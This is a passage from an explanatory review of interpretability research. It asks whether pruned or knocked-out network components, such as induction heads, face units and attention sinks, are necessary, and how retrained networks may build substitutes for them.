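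They traced the difference to how much the outcome still depended on chance. They trained two copies of a network from the same weights, showing each the examples in a different order, and then tested mixtures of the two trained copies. If the mixtures worked as well as the copies, the order had not mattered much. The full ResNet-50 passed this test only when the copies started from weights taken at least about 20% of the way through training, while a smaller residual network passed from 3%. Pruned networks matched the full network's accuracy only when they also passed the test.

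These results indicate that the removed weights contributed early in training, since the surviving weights could complete training without them once the full network had trained for a while. But choosing which weights to keep still required training the full network to completion, so the experiment doesn't provide a way to remove the others early.

### Small language models

Zhuang Liu and Mingjie Sun, who led the 2018 work, later took part in a similar test on language models. In *Small LLMs*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with the 8-billion-parameter design of Llama 3.1 on 200 billion tokens, removed about half of its weights by several methods, and trained what was left on another 50 billion. They compared each pruned model with two models of the same design that started from random weights. They trained one on the 50 billion tokens used after pruning and the other on all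 250 billion. The table gives average accuracy on eight tests.

| What the method removes | Pruned, 200 + 50 billion tokens | Scratch, 50 billion | Scratch, 250 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Layers (Minitron-depth) | 64.4% | 60.7% | 66.2% |
| Channels (Minitron-width) | 66.3% | 59.9% | 67.5% |
| Heads and feed-forward units (FLAP) | 66.5% | 57.7% | 65.1% |
| Channels and feed-forward units (Sheared LLaMA) | 65.9% | 58.4% | 65.3% |
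| Scattered weights (Wanda) | 68.1% | 61.6% | 67.2% |
| Scattered weights (SparseGPT) | 67.5% | 61.9% | 66.3% |

Every pruned model beat the scratch model trained on 50 billion tokens, but the pruned models had inherited weights already trained on another 200 billion. When the total number of tokens was equal, the results were mixed. Xu and colleagues conclude that scattered pruning keeps its advantage, while training from scratch can match structured pruning. The second claim holds for the two Minitron methods but not for FLAP and Sheared LLaMA, which also remove whole structures and stayed ahead. Many of these differences are only about a point, and each model was trained once, so random variation could have changed some of the rankings.

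Matching the number of tokens also gave the pruned models more total computation, because the full model uses nearly twice as much per token as a structurally pruned one. Training the large model and then the pruned one took about 1.6 to 1.7 times the computation of the 250-billion-token scratch run. With the same computation, a scratch model could train on roughly 400 billion tokens. Xu and colleagues also trained some scratch models on somewhat more than that, 500 billion, and these extended their lead over the Minitron models. For FLAP's design, the longer training did not fully make up for the lack of inherited weights. The scratch model caught up in accuracy, with 66.9% compared with 66.5%, but its perplexity on Wikipedia text was still worse, at 8.28 compared with 7.97.

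The advantage of pruning also depended on how much the team removed. When they cut the model from 32 layers to 2 and trained it on 50 billion tokens, it averaged 48.1%, no better than the 48.3% of a two-layer model trained from scratch on the same tokens. When they removed a similar share of the weights by cutting channels instead of layers, the pruned model kept an advantage of 5 points.

The damage immediately after pruning was a poor guide to these results. Removing half of the weights with Minitron-width raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 9.0 to 36,761. Training the pruned model on 50 billion tokens brought perplexity back to 9.01, and the model trained from scratch on 250 billion tokens reached 8.69. The channels looked indispensable when they were knocked out, but a model without them could achieve lower perplexity than the intact one.

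These tests left out distillation, which trains a small network to reproduce a larger one's predicted probabilities. For the word after "The cat sat on the", for example, the large network might give "mat" 60% and "floor" 20%, which gives the small one more information than the single word that actually followed. The published Minitron method distills after pruning, and Xu and colleagues say this could narrow or close the gaps where structured pruning fell behind. But distillation would make it harder to tell whether the removed parts were necessary, because they would still influence training through the intact network's predictions. A fair comparison would also train the scratch model by distillation from the same large network, with the same amount of computation.

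### Deleting layers and experts

Many studies of language models delete whole layers without training a smaller model for comparison. *SimDiff* (2026) reports that LLaMA2-7B kept over 91% of its performance after losing a quarter of its layers. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) reports that models that lose 20 to 25% of their layers can keep over 80% of their accuracy on tests that involve choosing an answer, but still struggle with arithmetic and with producing structured text, even after further training.

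Which layers seem redundant also depends on the test. In *Rethinking Layer Redundancy* (2026), choosing layers by their effect on perplexity mostly removed a continuous block in the middle and later part of the model, while choosing them by how far the model scored correct answers above wrong ones removed layers spread throughout it.

Some language models replace each feed-forward layer with a set of smaller networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. This saves computation, but the computer still has to store every expert. In *How to Score Experts for One-Shot MoE Expert Pruning*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study how to choose experts to delete. For a model meant for general use, they recommend judging each expert by the average strength of its output on the tokens it receives. For a model meant for one task, it also helps to consider how often the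 router chooses the expert.

*Router Sensitivity Under Lightweight Fine-Tuning Identifies Prunable Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) describes removing the lowest-ranked experts from every layer, along with their entries in the router, with no training afterward. The router then chooses among the remaining experts. If expert 5 is removed, a token that would have gone to experts 2 and 5 goes to expert 2 and the router's next choice. This differs from an ordinary zero ablation because another expert's output replaces the missing one. A small loss in performance may mean that the deleted expert did little, or that its replacement could do the same job.

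*Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) tested two versions of a method that prunes units inside the experts, using six models. The models kept about 90% or more of their performance after losing a quarter of these units, and between 44% and 88% after losing half.

### What successful pruning leaves open

If a pruned network performs as well as the original on a test, the removed parts aren't necessary for that performance, even if fine-tuning changed every remaining weight. The original network may still have used those parts, as the network that Voita and colleagues pruned probably used some of the heads they removed.

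Whether training needed the removed parts is a separate question. If the smaller network performs as well when trained from scratch as it does after pruning, training doesn't need those parts, at least once someone knows which design to use. If it still performs worse after longer training at a well-chosen learning rate, researchers can reset the surviving weights to their values from different points in the original run and retrain from each. This can show how long the removed parts had to be present.

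## Does a network trained without a component build a substitute?

A smaller network that performs well when trained from scratch may still rely on the function of the missing components, because it could have learned to carry out that function with other weights.

Retraining the two-input network without $x_1$ doesn't raise the loss, but that would also be true if $x_1$ were random noise that had never helped. To tell the two cases apart, we have to knock out $x_2$ in both the original and the retrained network. In the original network, with weights (1, 0), knocking out $x_2$ doesn't raise the loss, while in the retrained network it raises the loss by 1, because $x_2$ has taken over $x_1$'s function of supplying $x$. If $x_1$ had been noise, knocking out $x_2$ would have raised the loss by 1 in both networks.

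A network that performs nearly as well when retrained without a component therefore doesn't need that component, but it may still need the component's function. The zebrafish results were ambiguous in the same way, since the mutants stayed healthy partly by raising the activity of related genes.

### Recognizing faces without the face units

In *Competitive Retraining Reveals the Resilience and Reallocation of Functional Specialization*, Miao and Dobs (2025) studied a VGG16 network trained to recognize 1,714 people's faces and 423 kinds of object. In its last convolutional layer, they picked out the 20% of units whose removal most harmed face recognition, and chose object units the same way. Knocking out the face units cut accuracy on faces from 92.54% to 30.45%.

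They then trained the damaged network further. In some runs they disabled the face units only at the start, so that training could bring them back, and in others they kept the units off throughout. Either way, accuracy on faces returned to its original level or higher, as long as the training included faces. The network also recovered fully with both the face units and the object units permanently off.

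The network could therefore recognize faces without its original face units. It may have developed new ones, or spread face recognition across many units that each respond only weakly to faces. Miao and Dobs did not locate the replacements, so their experiment can't distinguish these possibilities.

Miao and Dobs checked one possible substitute, the original object units. In networks that had recovered without face units, knocking out these object units harmed object recognition about as much as it had before. They took this as a sign that the object units had not taken over face recognition. But a unit can serve two tasks, so the object units might have started contributing to face recognition without becoming less important for objects. Measuring how much face recognition accuracy falls when the object units are knocked out would be a more direct test.

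The experiment also removed units from a trained network and then fine-tuned it. All the earlier layers had learned their weights in a network with face units, and probably still supplied most of what a new face unit would need. Training a network from random weights without face units is harder to arrange, because any unit in the layer could become one.

### What induction heads do

Induction heads are hard to leave out of a network for the same reason. They are attention heads that learn to continue repeated text. Suppose a language model's tokenizer splits the name "Dursley" into "Durs" and "ley". When "Durs" appears again, an induction head attends to the token that followed it the first time and raises the logit of "ley". It relies on a head in an earlier layer, which adds to each token a record of the token before it. The induction head finds a token whose record matches the current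 token, and raises the logit of the token it finds. This works for any pair of tokens, even random ones.

In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to predict what comes later. They measured this ability by comparing the loss at the 500th token with the loss at the 50th. In every multi-layer model they studied, this measure improved suddenly early in training, just as induction heads formed. When they changed the models' design in a way that affected whether and when induction heads could form, the improvement shifted too. In small models, knocking out the induction heads greatly reduced in-context learning.

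Olsson and colleagues acknowledged that their evidence for large models was mainly correlational. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, adds that knocking out the head in the finished model shows only that the model needs it at that stage of training, not that the ability developed because the head formed.

### Knockouts that point to other heads

In-context learning can also mean, more narrowly, working out a task from a few examples in the prompt. A model that reads "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" should continue with "Cairo", which it can't copy from the prompt.

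Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output represents the task. To find the function-vector heads, they averaged each head's output over many prompts for one task, such as naming capitals. They then inserted that average into prompts with shuffled example answers and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

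Yin and Steinhardt knocked out induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, replacing each head's output with its average. Removing function-vector heads lowered accuracy on 19 tasks more than removing induction heads did, especially in the larger models. Removing induction heads still did more harm than removing random heads, but some induction heads also scored highly as function-vector heads. When they spared the top 2% of function-vector heads, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion parameters did about as little harm as removing random ones. Sparing the top induction heads made much less difference, and removing function-vector heads still lowered accuracy substantially.

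Olsson's measure reversed the ranking in all but the smallest models, with induction heads mattering more. The two measures test different abilities. Ordinary text often repeats itself, so a model that copies well predicts the 500th token better even if it is poor at inferring tasks. Induction heads remain essential when the task consists of repeated patterns. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes zeroing all the induction heads in three models that had to predict artificial token sequences. Performance fell to chance in the two smaller models and dropped sharply in the largest, while removing the same number of random heads had little effect.

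Yin and Steinhardt also followed seven models through training. Induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads had started out as induction heads, but no function-vector head became an induction head. They suggested that a model might need induction heads to develop function-vector heads, even if it hardly uses induction heads for these tasks once trained. Knocking out heads in a finished model can't test this, so they proposed removing induction heads during training.

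### Training without a reward for copying

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, a paper they later revised, did something close to this. Their method, HAPAX, leaves the architecture alone and takes away the reward for copying. If a pair of neighboring tokens has already appeared in the text, the second token of the repeated pair doesn't count toward the loss. In a program that contains "public static void" twice, the model still reads the second "static" and "void", but training ignores how well it predicted them. If $U$ is the set of positions that remain, the loss is

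$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{t \in U} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

The name comes from *hapax legomenon*, a linguist's term for a word that occurs only once in a text. The rule masked 31.7% of the 41.7 billion training tokens. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) found that whether induction heads form depends strongly on how often and how reliably pairs of tokens repeat in the training data, which is an independent reason to expect the rule to work.

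Şahin and colleagues trained two one-billion-parameter models, one normally and one with HAPAX. They tested copying by giving each model 25 random tokens, followed by the same sequence without its last token, which the model had to predict. At the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy was 66% lower than the normal model's.

A third model tested whether the drop came simply from training on fewer tokens. Its training ignored as many positions as HAPAX did, but chose them at random. After 5,000 steps, its accuracy on the copying test was 93.5%, compared with 93.7% for the normal model and 13.3% for HAPAX, so the choice of positions caused the drop. The control stopped there, about a quarter of the way through the full run. The gap between HAPAX and normal training was wider then than at the end, which suggests that some ability to copy returned later, even though training didn't reward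 it.

Şahin and colleagues were mainly interested in 34 tasks of the "Cairo" kind, where the model has to produce an answer instead of finding it in the question. Some of these tasks have so few possible answers that the right one often appears among the five examples. They therefore ran each task twice, the second time with examples that didn't contain the right answer.

| Kind of task | Normal | HAPAX | Normal, answer kept out | HAPAX, answer kept out |
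| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Letters and spelling (8) | 28.6% | 27.3% | 25.7% | 31.7% |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3% | 39.8% | 30.3% | 39.9% |
| Facts (11) | 18.1% | 18.8% | 12.4% | 21.4% |
| Translation of single words (8) | 4.3% | 6.1% | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| Judging whole passages (3) | 39.2% | 9.4% | 4.7% | 18.1% |
| All 34 | 20.6% | 19.5% | 15.1% | 22.1% |

The HAPAX model kept its ability to learn tasks from examples. Its accuracy began to rise at about the same point in training as the normal model's, but it did not show the sudden improvement on Olsson's measure.

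The lead of 22.1% over 15.1% is less impressive than it looks, because HAPAX not only stops rewarding repetition but also discourages it. Suppose "A B" appears early in a text and "A" comes up again. Training counts the model's next prediction only if something other than B follows, so the model learns that B is wrong. In a prompt where every answer comes after the same punctuation mark, such a model will tend to avoid the answers it has already seen. That hurts when the right answer is among the examples and helps when it isn't. When the task was to judge whether a passage is positive or negative, keeping the right answer out of the examples raised the HAPAX model's accuracy from 17.4% to 36.8% and lowered the normal model's from 64.6% to 2.7%, presumably because the normal model was repeating the only label it had seen.

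The rows for word forms and translation are more informative, because the right answer almost never appeared in the examples in either version. The higher scores there make it unlikely that the model lost the ability to do these tasks, but they don't prove that HAPAX made it better at them, because a model that avoids copying still has some advantage.

### The induction heads that remained

HAPAX weakened induction heads without eliminating them. Şahin and colleagues scored each head by how much of its attention went to the token it would need to copy. In the normal model, 12 of 128 heads scored above 80% at some point in training, compared with one in the HAPAX model. Of the ten highest-scoring heads in the HAPAX model, six made the token they attended to less likely, compared with two in the normal model.

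Some of this attention pattern seems to arise with almost no training of the heads that show it. Şahin and colleagues took the output of an early layer from a partly trained model, which already recorded each token's predecessor, and fed it into a model with random weights. The highest score among that model's heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122, although those heads had not been trained to attend to repeats. Some of the same heads later became the strongest ones in the trained models. Recording the previous token is also useful for other purposes, such as joining the pieces of a word, so a model may keep producing weak induction heads even when copying doesn't help.

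Function-vector heads still formed under HAPAX, and knocking them out still hurt accuracy. Learning tasks from examples therefore doesn't require a large group of strong induction heads, or their sudden appearance. But one strong induction head and several weak ones were present, and they may have been enough to serve as the stepping stone Yin and Steinhardt proposed.

A stricter version of HAPAX also masked pairs of similar tokens, such as "National" with and without a leading space. It masked 52.5% of the tokens and reduced accuracy on the copying test by 89%. Average accuracy on the 34 tasks fell to 10.9%, or 12.8% with the answer kept out of the examples. The weak induction heads may have been helping after all, or the model may have suffered from losing more than half of its training signal. A control that masked 52.5% of tokens at random would help separate these explanations, but Şahin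 and colleagues ran a random control only for the milder version.

The main comparison used one random start. Two more pairs of models, with different random starts, hardware and number formats, showed the same pattern. The normally trained models had 8 and 9 strong induction heads, and the HAPAX models had 1 and 2. In a pair of models with 2.8 billion parameters, the HAPAX model scored 25.2% on the 34 tasks and the normal one scored 23.0%.

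HAPAX removes a training signal rather than a component. Every head was present throughout training and could learn anything that lowered the remaining loss. This makes HAPAX more like the penalty on class selectivity than like retraining without a layer. It is also an advantage when testing whether a function is needed, because training puts less pressure on the network to build a substitute for something that no longer lowers its loss.

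### Removing the mechanism but not the incentive

Before settling on HAPAX, Şahin and colleagues tried to suppress induction heads directly, and these attempts failed in ways that show how substitutes arise.

They first added a loss penalty for the attention pattern that induction heads use. When they computed the penalty on random repeated sequences, the model learned to avoid the pattern there but kept it on natural text. When they computed it on the training text itself, the pattern weakened everywhere, and by the usual score the model had lost its induction heads. It could still repeat random tokens, though, because its heads had started to attend to a neighboring position and read the information from there.

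In another attempt, they reset a head to random weights whenever its score passed 30%. The heads formed again, and a model with 160 million parameters ended up with about three times as many induction heads as normal. When they also erased the optimizer's record of past gradients for those heads, training stalled and every head's score rose.

In both attempts, copying still lowered the loss, so gradient descent kept producing ways to copy. An ordinary retraining experiment also leaves the loss function unchanged, so we should expect a substitute if what the component does is useful and other parts of the network can learn to do it.

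The substitute may be worse than the original, though. In BERT, some heads normally learn to attend to grammatically related words. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) reports that suppressing this pattern past the point where an alternative strategy emerged damaged performance and kept the pattern from developing later. In such a case, the drop in performance from retraining without the component is the difference between how well the original mechanism and its substitute work.

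### Many ways to make an attention sink

Different transformer designs can produce attention sinks by different means. In most transformers, many heads put a large share of their attention on the first token, whatever it is, an effect linked to massive activations. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, traced how this works in the smallest GPT-2 model.

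GPT-2 adds a learned bias $b$ to every query. If $\tilde q_i$ is the rest of the query at position $i$ and $k_j$ is the key at position $j$, the attention score (before scaling) is

$$(\tilde q_i + b) \cdot k_j = \tilde q_i \cdot k_j + b \cdot k_j.$$

The last term doesn't depend on $i$, so it raises or lowers the attention score of position $j$ equally for every token. It is unusually large for the first position. The first feed-forward layer turns that position's embedding into a few massive activations, and the key weights convert these into a key that points in nearly the same direction as the bias.

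Ran-Milo and colleagues disrupted each part of this circuit and measured how much attention later tokens gave to the first one.

| Change to GPT-2 | Average attention on the first token |
| --- | --- |
| None | 56.3% |
| Query biases set to zero | 25.1% |
| First positional embedding replaced by the second | 1.7% |
| All feed-forward layers skipped | 28.3% |
| Key weights for the three massive activations set to zero | 36.7% |
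| As many random key weights set to zero | 56.3% |

Query biases, feed-forward layers and positional embeddings all matter for attention sinks in GPT-2. For each part, Ran-Milo and colleagues cite work on other transformers that lack it and still have sinks. A model without query biases could, for instance, get the same effect from a feature that has the same value for every token.

These were models that other researchers had trained, not versions of GPT-2 retrained with one part missing. The comparison shows that none of the three parts is necessary for a sink in general, but it doesn't show what GPT-2 would do if it were retrained without one of them. Ran-Milo and colleagues left the study of the other models' circuits to future work.

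The attention sink may be one of several ways to switch a head off. Qiu's gated models largely lack a sink but can still switch a head off. Whether such a model has built a substitute depends on how we describe the sink's function.

### Testing for a substitute

A test for a substitute should start with a measure of the function that doesn't depend on where in the network the function is located. Repeating random tokens is a good one, because a model can hardly do it without some form of copying. It revealed the copying from neighboring positions that the usual score for induction heads had missed. Accuracy on faces is less useful, because a network could score well with any method of recognizing them.

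If the retrained network fails a good test of the missing component's function and still performs well on the main task, it has no full substitute and doesn't need one. If it passes, the next step is to look for the components responsible.

Tasks that only one mechanism can solve help identify which mechanism a network is using. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found that language models have two ways of copying. Ordinary induction heads copy one token at a time, while "concept" induction heads copy the meaning of a whole word. In Llama-2-7B, knocking out the first kind stopped the model from copying random tokens but left translation intact, and knocking out the second kind damaged translation but not verbatim copying. The model could still copy English words after either knockout, so a test with English words alone would not have shown either effect.

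After losing 32 of its ordinary induction heads, Llama-2-7B paraphrased a sentence it had previously copied exactly. Llama-3-8B, asked to copy a short Python loop, instead wrote a one-line command with the same purpose.

Concept heads developed about as strongly under HAPAX as in normal training, so they weren't a response to the masking. They may still have helped with translation and similar tasks.

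A component that responds in the right way is a candidate substitute, but it may not perform the function. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) trained small language models to label names of people, places and organizations. From one of them, DistilBERT, they removed the half of the units that responded most distinctively to place names. The model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, fell from 0.937 to 0.034, then recovered to 0.928 after eight passes of retraining.

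Lo and colleagues then ranked the remaining units by how distinctively they responded to place names. Before the removal, the highest-ranking units were most common in the last layer, and afterward they were most common two layers earlier. Many of the units that ranked highest afterward had already responded to something similar. For example, one unit that had responded to "Bronze" and "Egyptian" came to respond to "Maltese" and "Malaysian" as well.

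This search would have been more convincing with a second knockout. The method ranks units relative to one another, so some rank highest however weakly they respond. A high rank also doesn't guarantee that a unit is important. In DistilGPT2, removing the top half of the units lowered the score less (from 0.434 to 0.385) than removing a random half did (from 0.443 to 0.219).

Sabry and Belz (2025) show in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* that a second knockout matters because a network can contain components with the right attention pattern and depend on them very little. They mixed snippets of repeated random tokens into the training data of some models to encourage induction heads, and kept the total computation the same as for models trained on natural text alone. In their smallest models, the snippets made induction heads appear in earlier layers, but removing the strongest induction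 heads lowered accuracy on a set of in-context tasks by 4.9% in the model trained with snippets and 22.6% in the one without. In the billion-parameter models, the drops were 14.5% and 19.5%, respectively.

Sabry and Belz also removed equal numbers of randomly chosen heads, and the effect on accuracy ranged from a 4.2% drop to a 17.0% gain. Because random removal alone can change accuracy this much, only the larger differences are meaningful, and a test for a substitute needs a control of this kind.

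Comparing how much the loss rises when a candidate is knocked out of each network, as in the two-input example, can also mislead. If the original weights are (3, −2), knocking out $x_2$ raises the loss by 4 in the original network but by only 1 after retraining without $x_1$. The rise is smaller even though the retrained network relies entirely on $x_2$, because much of the original rise came from co-adaptation. In larger networks, the components of two separately trained models also don't correspond automatically, so researchers first have to match them by function.

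Even a careful search can miss a substitute spread across many components. Removing any one of them might do little damage, and their individual responses might look unremarkable. Leavitt and Morcos faced this problem when they searched combinations of units for hidden class selectivity. Researchers can remove whole groups of candidates or combined directions, then retrain with those blocked as well. If performance recovers again, they have to repeat the search. Each round requires another training run, and the network may continue to form substitutes until there are no components left to remove.

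Intervening throughout training can avoid some of these rounds. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) introduces clamping, which fixes chosen signals inside a small transformer at every training step. In principle, researchers could hold a function's signal at an uninformative value from the start of training, then use the behavioral test to check whether the network had learned another way to perform the function.
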